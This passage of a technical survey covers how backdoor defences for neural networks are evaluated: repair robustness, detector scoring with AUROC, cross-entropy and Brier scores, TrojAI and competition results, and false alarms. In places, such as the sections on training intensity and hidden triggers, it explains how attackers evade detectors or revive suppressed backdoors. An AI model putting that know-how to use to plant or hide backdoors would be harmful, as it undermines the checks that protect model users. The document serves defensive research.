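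To test whether the coefficient predicts how easily a backdoor returns, they searched for slightly altered triggers that would work on the repaired models. For each attack, they correlated the altered triggers' success with the coefficient. They report a strong correlation "in most cases" and recommend the coefficient as an indicator of a model's security.

The evidence for that is thin. Each correlation is based on six points, one for each repair. Neural Cleanse left the ASR exactly unchanged for four of the seven attacks, so for those attacks one of the six points is probably an unrepaired model, which would have a coefficient of 1 and strengthen the correlation. The averages over all attacks don't follow the pattern well either. With full access to the model, altered triggers succeeded 96.0% of the time after FT-SAM and 96.5% after FST, despite their very different coefficients. When the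 experimenters could only send inputs and read the scores, the rates were 75.1% and 55.3%, the reverse of the order expected from their coefficients.

### Post-purification robustness

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested repaired models, which they call "purified", by training them a little more on a small set of images. Almost all of the images were clean, but a few had the trigger and the attacker's target label. If the ASR rose sharply, they took this as a sign that the model had kept part of the backdoor.

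Min and colleagues gave the same training to a clean model as a control. They included an idealised repair, "exact purification", which trains the backdoored model on images with the real trigger and the correct labels. A defender could not do this without knowing the trigger, but it shows what a thorough repair might achieve. The table averages their CIFAR-10 results over four attacks, with 5% of the original training data poisoned. Like Neural Cleanse, BTI-DBF works from a reconstructed trigger. PAM is their own repair method.

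| Model | ASR before retraining | ASR after retraining | Excess over the clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% | |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% | −0.5 points |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% | 81.2 points |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% | 95.6 points |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% | 84.5 points |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% | 91.2 points |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% | 89.4 points |
| PAM | 2.2% | 4.6% | 1.8 points |

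Before retraining, all of these models would pass any reasonable limit on ASR, and FST's ASR matches the clean model's. After retraining, five of the six practical repairs have an ASR above 80%.

The comparison with a clean model is necessary because training on triggered images can also plant a new backdoor. Min and colleagues used very few triggered images for this reason. They note that ten images with the *BadNets* trigger would raise a clean model's ASR considerably. Even with so few images, training with the Blend trigger raised the clean model's ASR from 0.9% to 8.1%. ANP's model reached 54.9% with the same trigger, so only the 46.8-point difference can count as evidence of a surviving backdoor.

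Not every backdoor came back. When the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training data, the model repaired with ANP had an ASR of 0.8% with the Blend trigger after retraining, below the clean model's 2.8%. With a larger network, ResNet-50, the model repaired with I-BAU reached only 17.9% with the BadNets trigger. How thorough a repair appears can therefore depend on the model.

Min and colleagues' clean model is a limited control because it had not been repaired, and a repair might itself make a model quicker or slower to learn a new trigger. *TARE* runs each repair on a counterpart of the backdoored model that was never poisoned, to measure how much the repair lowers accuracy. Retraining such a repaired counterpart would separate the effect of the repair from the effect of the old backdoor.

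*TARE* also requires a repaired model to keep a minimum level of its ability. This rule excluded 48 runs of RNP, a pruning repair, on public leaderboard models. The retraining test needs a similar rule, since a badly damaged model might resist a new backdoor only because it has trouble learning anything.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies a retraining test to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. After fine-pruning or CLP, the model regained a high ASR with as few as 50 triggered examples. After the paper's own repair, OrthoPurify, the ASR rose much more slowly. The comparison includes an unrepaired model but no clean one, so it shows that OrthoPurify resists retraining better than the other two repairs, but not how close it comes to removing the backdoor completely. The lack of a clean model matters especially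 because the test uses up to 500 triggered examples.

### Disagreement between the measures

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) used both measures on the same repairs in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. They calculated the coefficient over only the last ten convolutional layers, because early layers mostly pick up general features. Some values fell below 0, so they passed the result through a curve that keeps it between 0 and 1. On this scale, a clean model scores 0.12 and the backdoored model 0.88.

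The table shows their CIFAR-10 results averaged over the seven attacks for which they report both measures. BI-BAU is the version of their own repair method that can be run without knowing the target class.

| Repair | Rescaled coefficient | ASR after repair | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 0.48 | 15.5% | 44.1% |
| BTI-DBF | 0.14 | 17.7% | 71.2% |
| SAU | 0.12 | 5.1% | 80.4% |
| BI-BAU | 0.11 | 3.0% | 9.6% |

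SAU and BI-BAU have almost the same coefficient, close to that of a clean model, but the backdoor returned far more often after SAU. ANP has by far the highest coefficient, yet its models resisted retraining better than those of BTI-DBF and SAU. For the *BadNets* attack alone, ANP has a coefficient of 0.62 and an ASR of 3.6% after retraining, while SAU has 0.17 and 96.9%. (ANP and BTI-DBF each failed to stop one of the seven attacks in the first place, but leaving those out doesn't change the order.)

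The measures may give different results because the coefficient measures how similar the neurons' responses are, whereas retraining depends on how small a change in the weights would reconnect those responses to the target. A low coefficient is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor can't return.

A coefficient below the clean model's is no better than one equal to it. BI-BAU scored 0.014 against the Input-Aware attack, or about −0.56 on the original scale. The repaired model was less like the backdoored one than a clean model is, perhaps because the repair changed those neurons for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

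The retraining test also gives inconsistent results between papers. Two groups tested ANP and PAM on ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, with the *BadNets* attack and 10% of the training data poisoned. Min and colleagues measured an ASR after retraining of 100% for ANP and 1.5% for PAM, while Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured 3.6% for ANP and 58.1% for PAM, which reverses the ranking. Differences in starting models, repair settings or retraining data could explain this, but without a standard test, readers can't compare scores from different papers.

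Results for some attacks are hard to interpret even within one paper. Zhu and colleagues' version of the idealised repair had an average ASR of 10.0% after retraining, but 70.8% for Refool, an attack whose trigger looks like a reflection in glass. They report that clean models resisted the test well, so training with the real trigger and correct labels may have left part of this backdoor in place. SAU's 88.5% for Refool is therefore much weaker evidence against SAU than it would be if the idealised repair had scored 0%.

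### When suppression is enough

Both measures require the trigger and a clean model for comparison. The owner of a downloaded model usually has neither, so they can't use the measures to confirm that a repair has worked. Researchers can still use them to choose between repair methods.

How much the difference matters depends on what happens to the model next. If a company keeps a repaired model's weights fixed and only lets users send inputs, nobody outside the company can retrain it. The main danger is then that the original trigger still works, which ASR measures.

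A repaired model with a low attack success rate might still respond to an altered trigger, but altered triggers can also fool models that never had a backdoor. When Zhu, Liang and Wu could only query the repaired CIFAR-10 models, their altered triggers succeeded 59.9% of the time. The same method fooled clean models 57.0% of the time, so the old backdoors added only about 3 points. On Tiny ImageNet the figures were 40.8% and 14.0%, a difference of about 27 points.

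Min and colleagues found a clearer difference on CIFAR-10, where their altered inputs raised the ASR of repaired models by an average of 66 points but had little effect on clean models. They built the alterations using the outputs of a retrained copy of the repaired model, which an outside user wouldn't have, although they describe the method as needing only queries. Alterations built for one repair method succeeded 32.1% of the time on average against models repaired with other methods.

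Suppression is much weaker protection for a model that other people will fine-tune, particularly on data from the internet or from customers. An attacker who gets a few triggered examples into that data could bring a dormant backdoor back. An attacker could also plant a backdoor in a clean model this way, but would need far more examples. The retraining tests don't measure what happens when a user fine-tunes a repaired model on clean data alone.

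### Repairs designed to remove the backdoor

To find out why most repairs failed their test, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of its backdoored original. For most repairs, the ASR had risen above 20% by the time the backdoored model made up a little over half of the mixture. With exact purification, it stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored model's share passed about 80%. They conclude that ordinary repairs stop too close to the backdoored model.

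Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) is meant to move the model further from the backdoored one. At each training step, it computes the update for a model partway between the current model and the backdoored one, where the backdoor is stronger, and applies that update to the current model. Because the real trigger is unknown, PAM trains on triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF.

A larger step back lowers the ASR after retraining but also reduces clean accuracy. Against the Blend attack, increasing the step from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the ASR after retraining from 33.3% to 0.3%, while clean accuracy after the repair fell from 94.0% to 92.0%. Min and colleagues suggest choosing a step that keeps accuracy above a fixed limit, but in their main CIFAR-10 tests they used different steps for different attacks.

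Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that PAM depends too heavily on reconstructed triggers, which are poor when the backdoor relies on features that also matter for clean images. In their tests on ten attacks, PAM's ASR after retraining averaged 45.2%, compared with 12.5% for BI-BAU and 10.0% for the idealised repair. BI-BAU searches for perturbed images that the backdoored model assigns to the target class even though they still show their original content, then trains the model to label them correctly. Additional loss terms protect the weights that matter most for clean images.

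BI-BAU lowered average clean accuracy from 90.3% to 84.2%, about the same loss as SAU, which did far worse after retraining. It worked less well against some attacks that don't change any labels, such as SIG, which had an ASR of 33.8% after retraining. Against attacks designed to defeat BI-BAU, the ASR stayed below 9% after retraining, but clean accuracy fell by 17.6 points. Zhu and colleagues also adjusted its settings to the type of attack, which a model's owner usually doesn't know. They have tested it only on image classifiers and on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so how well it works on language models is unknown.

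Reese and colleagues report the TrojAI program's conclusion that removing a backdoor without harming normal performance is an unsolved scientific problem, and they warn that "residual vulnerabilities may persist" after a repair. The program's Fidelity score couldn't have revealed these vulnerabilities, because a fall in ASR earns full credit whether the repair removed the backdoor or only suppressed it.

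## Scoring how well a detector ranks models

Most detectors give each model a number, so the true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) depend on the threshold the tester chooses. AUROC needs no threshold, because it measures only how well the detector ranks the models. Cross-entropy and the Brier score treat each number as the probability that the model has a backdoor, and measure how far it is from the true label.

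### The ROC curve and the area under it

Suppose a detector scores five backdoored and five clean models. The table lists them from highest to lowest score. The last two columns of each row give the TPR and FPR if the detector flags the model in that row and every model above it.

| Score | Model | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Backdoored | 20% | 0% |
| 0.85 | Backdoored | 40% | 0% |
| 0.75 | Clean | 40% | 20% |
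| 0.70 | Backdoored | 60% | 20% |
| 0.60 | Backdoored | 80% | 20% |
| 0.40 | Clean | 80% | 40% |
| 0.30 | Backdoored | 100% | 40% |
| 0.20 | Clean | 100% | 60% |
| 0.15 | Clean | 100% | 80% |
| 0.05 | Clean | 100% | 100% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs of rates, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the detector flags nothing, to the top right corner, where it flags everything. As the threshold falls, each newly flagged model moves the curve up by a fifth if it is backdoored and right by a fifth if it is clean.

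AUROC is the area under this curve. Here the area consists of five columns, one for each clean model, and each column is 0.2 wide:

AUROC = 0.2 × (0.4 + 0.8 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.84

The height of each column is the share of backdoored models that scored higher than that column's clean model. Two of the five scored higher than the clean model at 0.75, four scored higher than the one at 0.40, and all five scored higher than each of the other three. Of the 25 possible pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, the detector put 2 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 21 in the right order, which is a share of 0.84 again. A tie counts as half a pair.

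AUROC is the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) interpret it this way in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, their account of a 2022 competition on image classifiers. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Adding more clean models of the same kind doesn't change the expected AUROC, but it would raise the accuracy of a detector that flags nothing. However, AUROC also covers thresholds at which the detector would flag most clean models, so some papers also report the TPR at a low FPR.

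An AUROC far below 0.5 is a sign that a detector is useful but ranks models in the wrong order. Reversing its scores turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7. The 2022 competition had a track in which entrants tried to hide backdoors from three known detectors, and the team with the lowest maximum AUROC among the three won. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that this rule rewarded entrants for pushing two of the detectors below 0.5, where reversed scores would have exposed the backdoors. Scoring each detector by its distance from 0.5 would have removed this reward. The winning team's maximum AUROC was 0.493, compared with 0.941 for ordinary backdoors. The winning methods still beat the organisers' own hidden backdoors after allowing for the flaw in the rule.

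AUROC also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested a detector for LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a language model to customise it. The detector measures how unevenly an adapter changes the different parts of the model. On 30 backdoored and 4 clean adapters for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, its AUROC was a perfect 1.000. But the highest clean score was 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ and the lowest backdoored score was 1.062 × 10⁻⁴, a gap of about 1%. A fifth clean adapter scoring slightly higher than the other four could have lowered the AUROC.

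### Grading the stated probability

Let p be the probability of a backdoor that the detector gives for a model, and let y be 1 if the model has a backdoor and 0 if it is clean. The two scores are:

Cross-entropy = average of −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower is better for both. Only one part of the cross-entropy formula applies to each model, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the truth. In the example, the backdoored model at 0.95 adds a penalty of −ln 0.95, or 0.05. The clean model at 0.75 adds −ln 0.25, or 1.39, because the detector gave it only a 25% chance of being clean. The table compares the ten scores with two variations.

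| Detector | AUROC | Cross-entropy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten scores above | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| The same scores divided by ten | 0.84 | 1.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 for every model | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 |

Dividing every score by ten leaves the order and the AUROC unchanged. But the new scores are very poor probabilities, since even the most suspicious model gets only a 9.5% chance of having a backdoor. This detector does worse on cross-entropy and the Brier score than one that gives every model a 50% chance.

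Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score, whose penalty for one model can't exceed 1. The cross-entropy penalty has no upper limit, so a detector that gave one clean model a probability of exactly 1 of being backdoored would have an infinite cross-entropy, however well it did on all the others.

### TrojAI's change of metric

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. NIST's *Results*, a guide to its leaderboard, lists the Brier score and AUROC as additional columns. A detector needed a cross-entropy below 0.3465 to pass the first round, according to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020).

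That pass mark is half of ln 2, and ln 2 (0.693) is the cross-entropy of answering "50%" for every model. A detector would just reach the mark if it assigned 71% probability to the correct answer for every model, or if it classified 89% of the models correctly and stated 89% confidence in each verdict.

NIST then ran the entries that had passed on the round's holdout set. The table shows each team's best result.

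| Team | Cross-entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| IceTorch | 0.225 | 0.971 |
| Perspecta | 0.281 | 0.920 |
| trojaicy | 0.399 | 0.895 |
| Cassandra-XF | 0.414 | 0.895 |

Two of the four teams missed the pass mark on the new models. Cross-entropy and AUROC ranked the teams in the same order in this round.

It mattered more for teams whose detectors were accurate but badly calibrated. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, nine in ten of the models it gives a 90% probability of having a backdoor do have one. Reese and colleagues write that the early detectors were often right at a threshold of 0.5 but scored poorly on cross-entropy because of their stated probabilities. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting these probabilities and learned to clip them, replacing extreme values with less extreme ones.

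Suppose a detector is right about 95 of 100 models and gives its verdict a probability of 99.9999% every time. Each of the five mistakes has a loss of 13.8, so the cross-entropy is 0.69, about the same as answering 50% for every model. If the team clips every probability to between 5% and 95%, the loss for each mistake falls to 3.0 and the cross-entropy falls to 0.20. The detector now easily beats the old pass mark, although its verdicts haven't changed.

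The program eventually made AUROC its main metric so that teams would work on telling backdoored models from clean ones rather than on calibration. This suited a research competition, but the owner of a single downloaded model still needs a threshold or a reliable probability, which a high AUROC does not provide.

Reese and colleagues report both scores for one team's detector, which uses simple statistics of a model's weights, such as their averages and extremes.

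| Round | AUROC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 12, malware detection | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 15, language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 17, malware detection | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 18, malware detection | 0.72 | 0.97 |

In round 18, the detector ranked 72% of the pairs correctly, but its cross-entropy was 0.97, well above the 0.693 for always answering "50%". A detector that gave the correct answer a probability of 38% every time would also score 0.97. Reese and colleagues attribute the high cross-entropy values to occasional mistakes made with high confidence. Less extreme probabilities could have improved the cross-entropy without changing the ranking.

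AUROC alone does not show those confident mistakes. Rounds 13 and 18 have similar AUROCs, 0.75 and 0.72, but an owner who trusted the stated probabilities would have been much worse off in round 18.

### An AUROC belongs to a detector and a set of models

The weight-statistics detector had an AUROC of 0.99 in two malware rounds and 0.72 in the third. An AUROC is therefore incomplete without the model population, the set of clean and backdoored models on which the tester measured it. NIST warns that its leaderboard scores apply only to the dataset used and don't show a detector's general quality.

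Model size is one reason for such differences. Reese and colleagues found that the same team's detection got worse as models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. A larger model has more weights over which to spread a backdoor's changes. They advise caution about this trend because larger models also give the detector more statistics to learn from, so it needs more example models. They consider trigger inversion, which searches for an input that switches the backdoor on, arguably the most successful approach across the program, particularly in the later rounds with larger models.

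The AUROC of Lelle's detector fell from 1.000 to 0.65 with a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, and to 0.56 with a small model from the Llama family. On the six Llama adapters, a related statistic, the average size of the weight changes, reached 1.000. The original statistic's perfect score was probably inflated, because Lelle had picked it as the best of 19 on the same adapters that produced that score. The exact values are also uncertain because there were only four clean adapters at each of the two larger sizes.

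A detector's AUROC can also depend on how the tester combines models. Lelle trained adapters of rank 8, 16 and 32 (a higher rank means a larger adapter). The AUROC was 1.000 within each rank, but larger adapters had higher scores, so a threshold set on rank 16 adapters missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

Suppose a tester pools equal numbers of clean and backdoored adapters of ranks 8 and 32, and every clean rank-32 adapter scores above every backdoored rank-8 adapter. These wrongly ordered pairs make up a quarter of all clean-backdoored pairs, so the AUROC for the pool is 0.75. An owner could avoid the problem by setting a separate threshold for each rank, because the file that comes with an adapter states its rank.

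Another difference is whether the testers trained their models from scratch. Reese and colleagues say that detection is much easier if all the models start from one public model, because a detector can subtract the public weights and look for oddities in the remainder. The testers therefore trained models from scratch when they could, but this would have been too expensive for language models. So an AUROC from a language-model round reflects an easier task, in this respect, than one from a round of small image classifiers.

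In the 2022 competition, Neural Cleanse's AUROC fell from 0.737 in the main detection track to 0.603 in the final round. The AUROC of MNTD, a detector that learns from example models, fell from 0.634 to 0.498. The final round used backdoors from one of the best hiding methods that entrants had submitted, but the task had also changed, because all the models in that round recognised handwritten digits. Unlike these older detectors, the best entrants had no drop, scoring 0.9998 in the main track, where they could train on labelled example models, and 1.00 in the final round.

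### Weak backdoors

Test sets usually contain only backdoors that work well. For example, TrojAI's question-answering round of August 2023 included a backdoored model only if it gave the attacker's answer with an F1 score above 0.75 on triggered inputs. F1, which gives credit for partly matching answers, served as the attack success rate.

Reese and colleagues report a study that used these rejected models, keeping those that did well on clean questions but had an F1 score below 0.75 on triggered ones. Most scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on the triggered questions, and none scored above 0.6. An attacker might accept a backdoor this weak if many people use the model or if the trigger can appear many times. A weak backdoor also needs fewer doctored training examples, which could make it harder to notice.

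They ran every detector that teams had submitted up to March 2024 on the weak backdoors and the original clean models. The median fall in AUROC was less than 0.05, which suggests that detectors in this round didn't depend much on how well the backdoor worked. The size of the fall had no strong relation to the original AUROC, so the small median doesn't seem to be due to detectors that were poor from the start and had little to lose.

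Language models gave very different results. In the April 2024 round, every trigger in a backdoored model had to succeed more than 95% of the time. The experimenters found 12 rejected models in which every trigger fell below that threshold, and tested the best detector from each team on them. Four of these detectors had an AUROC of 1.0 on the original test set, but their results on the weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. Some of these weaker backdoors may still have worked most of the time, since the only upper limit on their success rate was 95%.

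Some of that fall may come from how the experimenters chose the detectors. They took each team's best entry on the original test set, so entries that happened to suit those models had an advantage. The set was also small. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as six clean and six backdoored models, which makes 36 pairs of one clean and one backdoored model. One version of that paper's detector had an AUROC of 1.0 on the set, and another had 0.97, with one clean model scoring very high. A single misordered pair would give 35/36, or 0.972, so the two versions may differ by only one pair.

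Their method also suggests why weaker backdoors can be harder to find in language models. It looks for stretches of text in which the model gives every next word a very high probability, a sign that it has memorised a trigger and its target. Bhasin and colleagues note that some triggers produce a fainter pattern, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary phrases that the model has learned well.

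### Changing how intensively the attacker trains the backdoor

An attacker can also make a backdoor harder to detect by changing the training settings. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify film reviews or hate speech, and planted backdoors in it. They used three kinds of trigger (a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure) and three levels of training.

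| Training | Doctored examples | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When ASR reached 70% |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When ASR reached 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes over the data |

They tested three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS search for a trigger, and the third, a meta classifier, learns to recognise backdoored models from statistics of their weights. On an existing set of TrojAI models, PICCOLO had flagged 81% of the backdoored models, and DBS and the meta classifier had each flagged 69%.

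Two datasets, three triggers and three detectors gave 18 comparisons. Conservative and aggressive training both made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of them. In the most extreme case, the share of backdoored hate-speech models that the meta classifier flagged fell from 100% to 0%. The average attack success rate (ASR) was still at least 74% in every setting, and clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 95%.

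With conservative training, the model learns the backdoor only just well enough for it to work. A search may find the real trigger but fail to flag it because the model's response is too weak. With aggressive training, the model responds to the exact trigger but hardly at all to similar ones, so a search that improves its guess step by step gets no signal when it is close. Aggressive training also moves the weights far from those of the example models used to train the meta classifier.

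In these experiments, Yan and colleagues reported only the share of backdoored models flagged, which is the TPR at one threshold. Without AUROC, the results don't show whether the detectors ranked the models badly or just needed a different threshold. With the old threshold, Lelle's detector would also have had a TPR of 0% at rank 8, even though its AUROC was 1.000. The owner of a suspicious model would miss the backdoor either way, but changing a threshold is much easier than improving how a detector ranks models.

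The results also vary between datasets. PICCOLO found almost none of the backdoors in the film-review models, even with moderate training. An average over a mixed set of models, such as the 81% on the TrojAI models, can hide such a failure.

Later experiments found similar effects for other models and detectors. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested detectors on image classifiers. Its main tests used a low share of doctored images to make detection as hard as possible, and all the detectors did poorly. With 10% doctored images, the accuracy of an existing detector called MMBD was much higher, at 98% for the WaNet attack and 66% for BPP. The paper notes that the original tests of such detectors used much higher shares than its main tests.

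Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, changed the learning rate of clean models as well. The detector compares a language model's weights with those of clean models that start from the same public model. It raised no false alarms when all the models shared one training recipe. But when Khilar trained two of the six clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, both scored about 5% above the threshold and were falsely flagged. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the detector still flagged every backdoored model in the test. Yan and colleagues' experiment couldn't have revealed this problem because it varied the training of backdoored models only.

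### Naming the target and recovering the trigger

Some detectors also report what the backdoor does or what switches it on. The 2022 competition scored both kinds of report on image classifiers that all had a backdoor. It scored target-label predictions by the share of models for which the entrant named the right class. The best team reached 98.6%, compared with 55.7% for Neural Cleanse. Random guessing would have given about 6% over the four datasets.

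Entrants had to mark the trigger's position and shape in the image. The organisers scored these predictions by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and real triggers divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the real trigger is a 5-by-5-pixel square and the prediction is a square of the same size, two pixels too far right and two too low. They share 9 pixels and together cover 41, so the IoU is 22%.

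The best team had an IoU of 28.4%, far below the 98.6% score for the target. As the example shows, a prediction with a low IoU can still be in roughly the right place, and Mazeika and colleagues say that the winning predictions overlapped the real trigger most of the time. IoU doesn't check the colours or pattern inside the area, so even a perfect score wouldn't guarantee that the recovered trigger works.

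Another approach is to ask people whether they recognise the recovered trigger. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 competition in which 100 people saw images produced by the entrants' methods and picked the trigger from eight options. In images from a method called FEUD, 92% recognised a clownfish and 82% a smiley face. Only 5% recognised an elephant-skin texture, fewer than the 12.5% expected from guessing, so the images probably led people to choose a wrong answer.

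For language models, the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 used two measures, which Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in one model, ten for each of 100 target texts. Entrants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. Both measures use BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words and short phrases two texts share:

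Recall = average over the real triggers of the highest BLEU between that trigger and any predicted one

REASR = average BLEU between the target and the text that the model writes after a predicted trigger

REASR ("reverse-engineered attack success rate") measures whether a recovered trigger works, while recall measures whether it resembles one the attacker planted. The table includes two existing search methods, UAT and ARCA.

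| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 0.14 to 0.17 | Not given |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| Winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The organisers ranked entries by the average of recall, which measures how closely a team's triggers match the planted ones, and REASR, which measures how often they produce the target. The winning team scored 0.58, almost all of it from REASR. Its triggers nearly always produced the target, but they resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did. Maloyan and colleagues report that most entrants had a REASR close to 1. Random sentences have some recall because they share common words with the planted triggers by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts this baseline at 0.14 and questions whether methods of this kind are suitable for reliable audits.

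According to *MLRC-Bench* (2025), a later competition on models that write code also used recall and REASR. Someone who wants to know what the attacker planted needs high recall, but a substitute trigger that works may be enough for training the model to ignore the real one, even if its recall is low.

Some detectors score the whole model by the success rate of the recovered trigger (REASR). However, the search may happen to find a string that forces the target output even in a model without a backdoor. A high REASR is therefore evidence of a backdoor only if the same search yields a lower REASR on clean models.

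Bhasin and colleagues tried to tell planted triggers from accidental ones by slightly changing each string's characters, or adding a harmless phrase, and measuring how much the string's effect changed. They used five language models with one planted trigger each, plus other strings that competition entrants had found. The AUROC was 0.90 with added phrases and 0.84 with character changes. These values measure how well the method ranks strings, so readers can't compare them with the AUROC of a detector that flags whole models.

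Khilar's method extracts candidates for the trigger from the weights, and its scoring rule is stricter than BLEU in one respect. The top candidate in the whole vocabulary must be a piece of the real trigger, and a near-synonym doesn't count. But one piece is enough, so "ledger" counts as a success for the trigger "Quartz ledger:". By this rule, the method succeeded on 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. It failed on all eight models that Khilar trained with a penalty designed to hide the backdoor from the method, although the attacks still succeeded every time. In all eight, the real trigger was still the top candidate in at least one part of the network. A rule that accepted a short list of candidates would have counted these models as successes, but Khilar didn't measure how many false alarms such a list would cause on clean models.

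Neither rule works well when the trigger is a topic or style rather than fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The Microsoft scanner that flagged 36 of 41 backdoored language models relies on the trigger appearing in text the model generates freely. With the Harry Potter backdoor, only 1 of 512 such texts related to the trigger. The experiment tested only the scanner's first step, so it doesn't give a detection rate. The scanner's 36 successes were all on backdoors with a fixed output.

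## False alarms on clean models

Most models that an organisation checks for backdoors are probably clean, so even a small false-positive rate (FPR) can produce more false alarms than real finds. If 1% of 10,000 downloaded models have a backdoor, a detector with a true-positive rate (TPR) of 90% and an FPR of 5% would flag about 90 backdoored models and 495 clean ones.

| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
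|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Suppose a detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. If 100 of 10,000 models have a backdoor, it would flag 585 models, of which only 90, or 15%, have a backdoor. Benchmarks usually contain about as many backdoored models as clean ones. In an evenly split benchmark of 10,000 models, the same detector would flag 4,500 backdoored models and 250 clean ones, so 95% of its flags would be correct.

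If b is the share of all models that have a backdoor, the general formula is:

Share of flags that are correct = b × TPR / [b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR]

If 1% of the tested models are backdoored and a detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, about 15% of its flags are correct. Raising the TPR to 100% would increase that share only to 17%. Keeping the TPR at 90% and lowering the FPR to 1% would increase it to 48%, and lowering the FPR to 0.1% would increase it to 90%.

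Suppose this detector flags 585 of 10,000 models, and 495 of those are clean. It could still be useful to an organisation that examines flagged models by hand, because the organisation would have far fewer models to examine. An organisation that rejected every flagged model would throw away the 495 clean ones. Nobody knows how many downloaded models have backdoors. If only one in 1,000 does, fewer than 2% of the detector's flags would be correct.

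A second detector could check the flagged models. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent of the first's, it would flag 81 of the 90 backdoored models and about 25 of the 495 clean ones. About 77% of the models flagged twice would then have a backdoor. The gain is smaller if both detectors tend to flag the same clean models, which seems to have happened in the TrojAI program.

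### The anomaly index

Many detectors for image classifiers give each class a score and look for an outlier. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest trigger that makes the model assign other images to that class. The target class of a backdoor should need an unusually small trigger. To decide what counts as unusual, Neural Cleanse and several later detectors use an anomaly index:

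Anomaly index = |score of the class − median score| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between the scores and their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the scores are normally distributed. Pang and colleagues leave this factor out of their short definition. The usual cutoff is 2.

Suppose the smallest triggers for the ten classes of a model cover 20, 40, 44, 46, 48, 50, 52, 53, 55 and 58 pixels. The median is 49 and the MAD is 4.5, so the denominator is 6.7. The class with the 20-pixel trigger has an index of 29 / 6.7, or 4.3, and the detector flags it. But if a clean model had the same trigger sizes, except for 35 pixels instead of 20, that class would have an index of 2.1 and the detector would flag the model too.

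Pang and colleagues write that a class with an index above 2 typically has a more than 95% probability of being an anomaly. About 95% of ordinary scores lie within two standard deviations of the middle, but this doesn't mean that 95% of the classes outside that range are backdoor targets. As with whole models, that share depends on how many targets there are.

Each class in a clean model also adds a chance of a false alarm. Pang and colleagues allow for this by scoring a clean model on its largest index. If the classes' scores are independent and normally distributed, each class has a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the median, and the chance that at least one of K classes does so is 1 − 0.977ᴷ. Only the lower side counts because unusually large triggers don't suggest a backdoor.

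| Classes | Clean models with at least one class beyond the cutoff |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21% |
| 20 | 37% |
| 43 | 63% |
| 100 | 90% |

Under the same assumptions, an FPR of 5% would require a cutoff of about 2.6 for ten classes and 3.0 for 43. A higher cutoff would miss more backdoors, and some already score close to what chance would produce. In Pang and colleagues' tests, Neural Cleanse gave the target class of the IMC attack an average index of 1.66, while the most extreme class of a clean ten-class model would average about 1.5 by chance.

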